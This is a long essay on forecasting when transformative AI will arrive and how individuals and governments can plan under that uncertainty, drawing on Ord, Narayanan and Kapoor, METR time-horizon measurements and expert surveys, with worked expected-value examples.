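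Narayanan accepts that this would count against the speed limit. GPT-6 Astra's rapid progress at learning the unexplained rules of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for Cotra's view. Its much lower score on workplace automation suggests that this skill had not yet fully carried over to office work.

Cotra worries more that the early effects will be hidden. AI companies could use their best systems mainly to develop better ones, with just enough product work to keep investors interested. Outsiders would see fairly modest tools for a few years and then suddenly meet a system that could do almost anything with little preparation. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he thinks much of the learning has to come from customers' use. But he says records of AI leading teams and moving significant sums of money inside these companies would substantially change his views. He also told Cotra it would be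 "a big shift" if a general-purpose assistant that could reliably send emails and book flights arrived in 2025 or 2026. Either development would be a better trigger for revising a plan than a declaration of AGI.

### Support and second thoughts

The argument still had supporters in 2026. The economist Amitrajeet Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the case for treating AI as a powerful but ordinary technology compelling. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat AGI as an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. By contrast, the 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, a wish the author admits to sharing.

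The year's mathematical breakthroughs don't refute the view on its own terms. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the view, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. Testing it therefore requires evidence about how people use AI rather than news from laboratories.

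Narayanan and Kapoor revised one point in the guide. They had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that changing how organisations work will take much longer. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

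They also deny that "normal" means predictable. Even if AI stopped improving, they write, its social effects three to five years ahead would be "anyone's guess". They point to the surprising popularity of AI companions, and to the wave of election manipulation that many people expected but that hadn't materialised. They want institutions that can adjust quickly to surprises.

Their largest concession is that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI succeeds in improving itself. They doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because better software can't remove obstacles in the outside world. But they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Someone who relies on their view for a thirty-year commitment therefore can't count on small corrections being enough.

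## The view that one should plan for a wide spread of dates

A planner who can't tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right can give some probability to AI transforming the world within a few years and some to its taking decades. She can then ask how each of her plans would do in both cases. Toby Ord recommends this in the Forethought essay. He thinks most people should have "broad" timelines, with their probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones.

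Ord begins with the disagreement among experts. In early 2025 Dario Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years near one of those dates has to be nearly sure that the people near the other have misread the evidence. Ord thinks that confidence is unreasonable, because when equally well-informed people disagree, the other side is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

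### What a single year leaves out

Many forecasters are individually very uncertain too. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the lead author of a scenario called *AI 2027* and a well-known advocate of short timelines. In the early 2026 forecast that Ord cites, Kokotajlo gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 28 percent chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent later still. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast much earlier, in a revision published as *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

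No single year sums up the older forecast well. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo thought TED-AI would probably not arrive by then. The median was 2030, four years away, and Ord says most people would take "four years" to mean "between three and five". Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance to arrival within about a year and another 10 percent to arrival after 2050. Ord imagines a policy maker replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. That undersells the forecast, but Ord considers it a better summary than "four years".

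Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three years away to a hundred. On that forecast, people who warn that AI could transform the world in a few years are right, and so are people who say it will more likely take ten or twenty. The two groups often seem to disagree because one stresses the dates that would matter most and the other stresses the most likely dates.

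Someone who plans around a single date, such as 2038, will also give full value to a project that pays off in 2031 and none to one that pays off in 2041. On Ord's figures, the first project has about an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, and the second still has a chance somewhat below half.

### Does disagreement justify a wide range?

The simplest way to turn several forecasts into one is to average their probabilities for each year. Ord thinks you could do a lot worse than this with the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil made in 2023. The average is wider than a typical forecast in the group, because

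variance of the average forecast = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose three forecasters expect AI in 3, 10 and 20 years, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Their combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 8.6 years, roughly 70 percent wider than each individual forecast, because they disagree.

Averaging forecasts makes sense if one forecaster is right and we don't know which, but less sense if each holds a different piece of the evidence. If one witness knows that a man left the house after nine and another knows that he left before ten, together they know that he left between nine and ten, and averaging their guesses would lose that information. AI forecasters are mostly not in this position. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different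 conclusions. They disagree about what the evidence means, so sharing evidence won't resolve their disagreement.

Some of the disagreement isn't real, however, because Amodei and Erdil were predicting different things. A planner who averages their dates is partly averaging two definitions. Yet even the full spread of opinions may be too narrow, since forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives and may all be making the same mistake.

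Disagreement alone is a fairly weak reason for a wide range of dates, because people disagree about plenty of questions that have clear answers. It is a much better reason when nobody has a track record we could use to decide whom to believe. Nobody has one here, because the arrival of AGI is a one-off event that hasn't happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI predictions which found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed.

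### What the chance of an early date does to a plan

Let T be a plan's payoff time, and let F(T) be the chance that AI crosses the threshold before then. The plan's expected value is

(1 − F(T)) × V₁ + F(T) × V₂

where V₁ is the plan's value if it pays off first and V₂ is its value if AI gets there first.

Ord applies this to writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's future, he once thought there wasn't enough time left to write another. He now puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within the five years a book needs at only about one in five. Even if AI's arrival would make the book worthless, its expected value is still about 80 percent of what it would be if AI were no concern.

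The answer changes for someone who thinks F(5) is 0.85, because the book then keeps only 15 percent of its value. Whether to write the book depends on the alternatives. The table compares a book worth 100 with a set of essays worth 40 that yields its value in one year. Apart from Ord's one in five, all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Assumptions | F(1) | F(5) | Essays | Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
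| Ord's chance, nothing of value afterwards | 5% | 20% | 38 | 80 |
| Early arrival, nothing of value afterwards | 40% | 85% | 24 | 15 |
| Early arrival, each keeps a fifth of its value | 40% | 85% | 27 | 32 |

When neither project is worth anything afterwards, the book is the better choice as long as

(1 − F(5)) / (1 − F(1)) > 40/100

The left side is the chance that AI stays below the threshold in years two to five, given that it did in year one. If F(1) is 40 percent, the ranking flips when F(5) passes 76 percent. A book ten times as valuable as the essays would still rank higher if F(5) were 85 percent. Ord makes a similar point when he guesses that, if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI. People's best options are often several times better than their second best.

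The table's last row applies to a planner who expects AI early. At F(5) = 0.85, most of the weight in the formula falls on V₂, and the book is ahead again if each project keeps just a fifth of its value. Such a planner should probably spend less time refining the date and more time asking what the plan would be worth after AI arrives.

A degree brings extra pay every year, so the student has to apply the rule to each year's extra pay separately. Suppose the chance of AI crossing the threshold is the same every year until it happens, and that her extra pay stops at once when it does. She needs between five and six years of extra pay to recover the cost of her degree. If the chance over five years is 20 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year, she could expect around 15 years of extra pay from a forty-year career. If the chance over five years is 85 percent, she could expect about half a year.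 She breaks even at roughly 10 percent a year, or a little over 40 percent over five years.

Now suppose accountants keep their extra pay for ten years after AI crosses the threshold, because firms and regulators are slow. Even with the 85 percent forecast, she could expect about eight years of extra pay, and the degree would cover its cost. How fast employers adopt AI could easily matter more to her than when AI becomes able to do her job.

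### The range after autumn 2026

It is unclear whether one in five is still a sensible figure. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Ord kept his median of 2038 but said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Their most aggressive model, run less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer at less than 4 percent.

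That surprise is a reason to move the whole range earlier, and Ord's one in five now looks too low. It is also a reason to distrust a narrow range. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had barely changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident". The November revision followed within three months. These are careful forecasters who publish their mistakes, but their confidence was still a poor guide to how soon they would change their minds.

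Other evidence from the same month points to later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Extrapolated benchmark results imply that the best models in September should have succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 27 hours. Naam's figures imply that the models actually reached that success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The comparison isn't conclusive, because researchers may delegate some tasks that nobody could do, and because Anthropic, which has published less of this data, may be well ahead of both. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain away completely.

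Someone who can't decide between Ord's figures and the early ones can average them, as Ord suggests doing with experts. That gives an F(1) of about 22 percent and an F(5) of about 52 percent. The essays are then worth 31 and the book 47, so the book is still the better choice. The essays would be the better choice if the book were only one and a half times as valuable as them.

A wide range of dates doesn't justify every long plan, though, because what matters is how much of the probability falls before the plan's benefits are due. Kokotajlo's older forecast was very wide, stretching past 2050, but it put a 63 percent chance on TED-AI arriving by January 2033. For a book due in 2033, it makes no difference whether the remaining 37 percent is spread over ten years or two hundred.

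### Hedging and sharing out the work

Uncertainty can tempt people to pick the date that suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because the experts also consider a quiet year credible. Waiting for experts to agree on a date is no better, since they probably won't until the events are under way.

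Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early AI than its probability alone would justify. The world will be least prepared if AI comes early, so effort spent preparing for that case may achieve more. Suppose a group of 30 people sees a 20 percent chance of early arrival, and each doubling of the number of people preparing for either case adds the same amount of value. The group should assign six people to the early case and 24 to the late one. If success in the early case matters twice as much as success in the late one, it should assign ten people to the early case and 20 to the late one.

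There is a reasonable argument for going further and giving early dates extra weight. It is easier to design a policy for a world much like today's than for the world of 2040. Early AI is probably more dangerous, because people will have had less time to make it safe. Work done in a hurry often stays useful if AI arrives late, whereas a ten-year research programme is no help if AI arrives in three years.

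Ord accepts some of this but suspects that people who work on AI safety may already have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it. They risk missing work whose benefits compound over time. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, and after 17 years more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. A rule of working only on projects that pay off within three years would have excluded both.

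One person can't easily divide her effort in the same proportions as a group. If she spends a fifth of her week on emergency plans and the rest on a PhD, she may do both badly. In the Wiblin interview, Ord says that individuals should specialise and the group should be balanced. That requires some coordination, usually by funders and career advisers, because people who all plan around the same most likely date will tend to choose the same kind of project.

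Long projects also have to suit a world that has changed. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. Ord points out that by 2035, China might have had thirteen years under American export controls to build its own chip industry, and a financial crash might have put some of today's leading AI companies out of business. He therefore advises people with long plans not to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. Whether a project is worth starting can also depend on when transformative AI arrives. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten.

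### Plans that can change course

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. They recommend strategies that are flexible (able to pursue different goals as circumstances change), adaptive (able to respond to developments that nobody foresaw), and robust (able to withstand shocks). They consider the first two qualities particularly important, because even a sound investment may not be enough if AI develops faster than expected and the investment can't be changed.

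Planning for a wide spread of dates means starting with measures that are useful whatever the date. A government that hires people who understand AI and can test it will benefit whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. The value of other policies depends on the date. Strict safety rules that take effect immediately make most sense if AGI is near, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes most sense if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues ask officials to be open about which assumption they are making.

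People who hold this view think preparing early has drawbacks. Complicated rules favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued because of a badly designed law. A large enough possible catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution, so the argument for preparing needs some limit.

Keeping options open also costs money, and the same kind of arithmetic shows when it is worth the cost. Suppose a company can build a power station all at once for $1 billion, or in two halves for $550 million each. Building in halves costs $100 million more if both are built. But if there is a 30 percent chance that demand collapses before work starts on the second half, the expected cost is $935 million. Leaving aside the income lost by building more slowly, the two-stage plan is cheaper whenever that chance is above about 18 percent. So a company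 doesn't need a confident forecast to prefer a plan it can stop.

A planner needs triggers for changing course. Sarma and colleagues propose two for anyone whose plans assume that AGI is a long way off. One is a demonstration that AI can complete multi-week software projects by itself. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research, which is close to the trigger MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest.

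### Whether either trigger has been met

For software, the answer depends on the type of project and how often the AI has to succeed. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. The 27 hours in Naam's comparison, more than three working days, refers to tasks that a computer can check and that models get right 80 percent of the time. If success half the time were enough, the tasks would be longer and might already be ones that take an expert weeks.

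Few test tasks are that long. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had 31 that take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of them, and its staff estimated the times for the rest. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

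Records from real work are less impressive. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which works under human direction and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. An AI system may well have finished a tidy project that would have taken a programmer weeks, but the trigger has probably not been met for the untidy projects that make up most of the work.

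The trigger for AI research is harder to judge because "50 percent of research" could refer to money, tasks or time. The heaviest users among the researchers in Udinmwen's report spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, so AI may already account for more than half of what their employer spends on some of them.

Measuring AI's share of research by time gives a different result. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If research were a series of tasks and AI did its share instantly, that share would be 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41 percent of the original work. If AI did its share only five times as fast as people, the share would be about 51 percent. This calculation ignores shortages of computing power, and METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be well above or below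 half.

AI does much less of the work of deciding what to study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The research trigger may therefore have been met at Anthropic, if one counts tasks or hours and leaves out judgement, but outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. That may be true, but a government can't build a policy around a trigger it can observe only with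 a company's permission.

### Whether a trigger leaves time to act

A trigger is useful only if people have time to notice it and respond before the damage occurs. Noticing can take a while even without redactions. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. An official who reviewed progress every December could find AI doing two-day tasks at one review and sixteen-day tasks at the next. A forecaster who had joined METR describes a similar experience in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). The forecaster's 14 January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

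Responding usually takes longer. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years of legislation to prepare, even if labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, a legislature that starts work when the research trigger is met may have about a year, and most couldn't finish in time. Legislatures would do better to pass the law now and have the extra benefits start automatically when unemployment reaches a stated level.

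Sarma and colleagues are wary of such automatic responses. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and that no single achievement changed policy much. They prefer to use their indicators to guide regular reassessment, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify in advance. Their worry is fair when a response is expensive or hard to undo. But the exams may have changed policy so little because nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks came with an agreed response, and it did affect the release of GPT-6 Astra.

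A sensible compromise is to take small, reversible steps at early signs and save those that are harder to reverse for stronger evidence. Before she enrols, the accounting student could decide to check each spring how many trainees the large firms are hiring. If the number fell by a fifth, she might add courses that would let her change subject, and if it fell by half, she might leave. She would have to choose those thresholds herself, but she could check the hiring numbers without anyone's permission, and she would still have time to avoid paying for the rest of her degree.

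## When the threshold will be crossed

The student's yearly check on trainee hiring helps only if hiring falls before she has paid for most of her degree, so she also needs some idea of when AI will be able to do the work. The forecasts published in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century.

The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates of any detailed forecast. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. A company has a SAR when it would prefer its automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters' individual estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

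Two founders of Google DeepMind give dates nearly as early. Digg reports that on 25 November Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. Kanchwala reports that Demis Hassabis has narrowed an earlier forecast to two to three years. In November, Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

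The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the threshold to be crossed much later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also polls superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting geopolitical events. For its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

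| Who | When asked | Threshold | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Extrapolation, simulation and judgement | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | The same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Personal judgement | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | Group judgement | About 2028 |
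| Demis Hassabis | Second half of 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Personal judgement | Two to three years |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Poll | Median 2047, if this century |
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Poll | Median 2050, if this century |

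Sarma and colleagues add that in early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fell in the 2030s, between those of the two camps.

TED-AI and the institute's threshold are both close to full human-level intellectual capability, but the dates forecast for them are two decades apart. Adjusting for the forecasts' conditions doesn't close the gap. The panel's medians are conditional on such AI arriving this century, so they are too early for anyone who doubts that it will. The AI Futures Project's medians are conditional on no slowdown. For someone who gives a long pause a one-in-five chance, a 50 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028 falls to 40 percent.

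The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Some of its members would probably give earlier dates now, but it is hard to believe that they would all move theirs up by twenty years.

### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

In August the group was mainly forecasting an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". A leading AI company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues estimated its arrival from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait in months is then

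d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is uplift today, U is the uplift that an automated coder would give, and d is the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The quantity u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Nobody knows the uplift, u, very well. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 delays the automated coder until May 2029, while an uplift of 4 brings it forward to September 2027, a difference of twenty months.

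The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. All the methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But a better model raises uplift, revenue and task length together, so if progress changed speed, all the methods would be wrong in the same direction.

That seems to be what happened. The November forecast is about SAR, which requires good research ideas as well as good code, and it starts from METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several recent trends to the level they would expect of a SAR:

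| Trend | When it reaches SAR |
|---|---|
| "Research taste", roughly skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on an index of general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| How much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These extrapolations are cautious in leaving out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, but two of them boldly rely on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity.

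The group's simulation model does allow AI to speed up research. Lifland and colleagues run it many times with different assumptions about quantities that nobody can measure, then keep only the runs that match METR's estimate for November. The median date for a SAR in the remaining runs is February 2027. If the runs must also show a much smaller speed-up in May, the median moves later, because runs that fit both months have less of a sudden surge.

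Filtering a model like this makes sense if the model is basically right and only its settings are in doubt. But a speed-up as large as the one the group now accepts appeared in fewer than 4 percent of even Kokotajlo's August runs. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the model in August, and who thought a speed-up of that size had a 30 percent chance if the model was wrong, should be only about 55 percent sure of the model after November. The few surviving runs may be a good guide to 2027, or they may be runs in which a faulty model happened to produce the right number.

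Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault themselves but reached no strong conclusion. Their overall forecast, "sometime in 2027", is rightly less precise than the model's forecast of February.

### The length of task that AI can finish

METR's time horizon was the basis of the group's original model and is probably the best-known measurement in AI forecasting. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on a range of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to its results, which one can write as

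P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how fast that chance falls as t increases. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half.

In 2025 the horizon was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest value at about a working week, for models including GPT-6 Astra, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. That doubling time fits the growth since o3 well, because going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings, and the two models were released seventeen months apart.

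A model with a one-week horizon fails half of all week-long tasks, so an employer cannot rely on it to do a week's work unsupervised. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which did not pass three hours until April 2026.

Suppose full human-level ability at software required a horizon of one working year, 50 times the present value. AI would reach that around May 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or around the end of 2029 at the older rate of seven months. But nobody knows whether a year is the right length. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo cut the 80 percent horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At his doubling time of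 four months, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

Lifland and colleagues think there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. They also point out that forecasters disagree about whether doublings will keep getting quicker, which might happen if a two-month project requires mostly the same skills as a one-month project. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took a fifth less time than the one before, the horizon would pass every finite length within 18 months. If every doubling took 3.6 months, a one-week horizon would reach 32 weeks in the same time.

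Measurement errors move these dates only modestly if they affect all models alike. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to account for uncertainty in METR's human times, since some tasks had few successful human attempts and some had none. Plausible errors could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to little more than four months of progress. The analysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

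Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between about two and thirty minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth in the trend took little improvement in the models. Models passed that range some time ago, so the finding is no reason to expect a slowdown now.

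The choice of tasks has a much larger effect than either of these. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the author thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's.

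Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is far larger. For the same models at 80 percent success, Naam estimates that the time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times the one OpenAI recorded among its own staff, and 41 times Google's. If the horizon for real work were 1/33 of the benchmark horizon and grew at the same rate, every date based on the time horizon would be about a year and a half later. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

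The true gap is probably somewhere between those estimates. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability index, so errors in that step can make the estimated gap too large or too small. But the direction agrees with METR's own November results. In tests by METR's staff, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as they had at designing evaluations. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when it takes months to learn whether an idea was good. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

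### How far the definition moves the date

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Some answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about the "full automation of labour". The median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation is very strange given their definitions. HLMI is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts defined full automation as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for employers to put the machines to use. Perhaps respondents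 did imagine that, but the definition does not require employers to use the machines.

A more likely explanation is that "every task" makes people think about software, while "any occupation" makes them think about surgeons, nannies and priests. Whatever the cause, the wording alone shifted the answer by more years than most people work. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and estimates that the median expert thinks the automation of all tasks or occupations is 20 percent likely by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. A quarter of the experts gave it a 1 percent chance or less by 2048. Both questions included physical work, so they set a higher bar than the one that matters for the student.

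The projected date is much earlier if the threshold is lower. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" standard by 2030, with success rates between 88 and 97 percent.

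That would still leave a good deal for people to do. If a set of accounts takes 20 steps and AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36 percent of the time, unless something catches the errors. Clients also rarely pay an auditor for minimally sufficient work. So even if the forecast of 2030 is right, the threshold could be crossed much later.

Legg and Hassabis work at the same company and see much the same evidence, so their forecasts probably differ mostly because they define AGI differently. Legg's minimal AGI is a much lower bar than Hassabis's full range of human abilities. People who think progress is fast would expect a gap of a year or two between those milestones.

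Readers sometimes misread the question as well as the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism, according to a note to its *Introducing LEAP*. The predicted share can differ widely from the probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would still answer 23 percent if they were also certain that 23 percent of panellists would call it rapid.

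### The record so far

Outside experts have given roughly the same date for more than a decade. In Müller and Bostrom's survey (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. That survey set a lower bar for machine intelligence than later ones, so experts now in effect expect more by the same date. But the stability is partly an accident. AI Impacts' median for HLMI dropped by 13 years between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, and its median for full automation dropped by 48 years.

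Forecasts about particular abilities are easier to check, because results are already available for some of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' expectations with 18 months of results. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and 97 percent in 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd had just joined. The best models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

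Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a newer AI Impacts survey of over 1,000 researchers, run in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly the chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

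Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

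Stretching Hassabis's estimate of two to three years in the same way puts the arrival of AGI between 2028 and 2035. This rule is crude, since an error on six-month promises may not scale up to three-year forecasts, but applying it gives company forecasts more credit than many people would have given them in 2025.

Todd's scorecard has two limitations for the student. Most of the forecasts concern benchmarks and famous problems, where a computer or a mathematician can check the answer, and AI has improved fastest in exactly those areas. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. So although forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities, a student worried about pay shouldn't simply assume that the economic effects will come early too.

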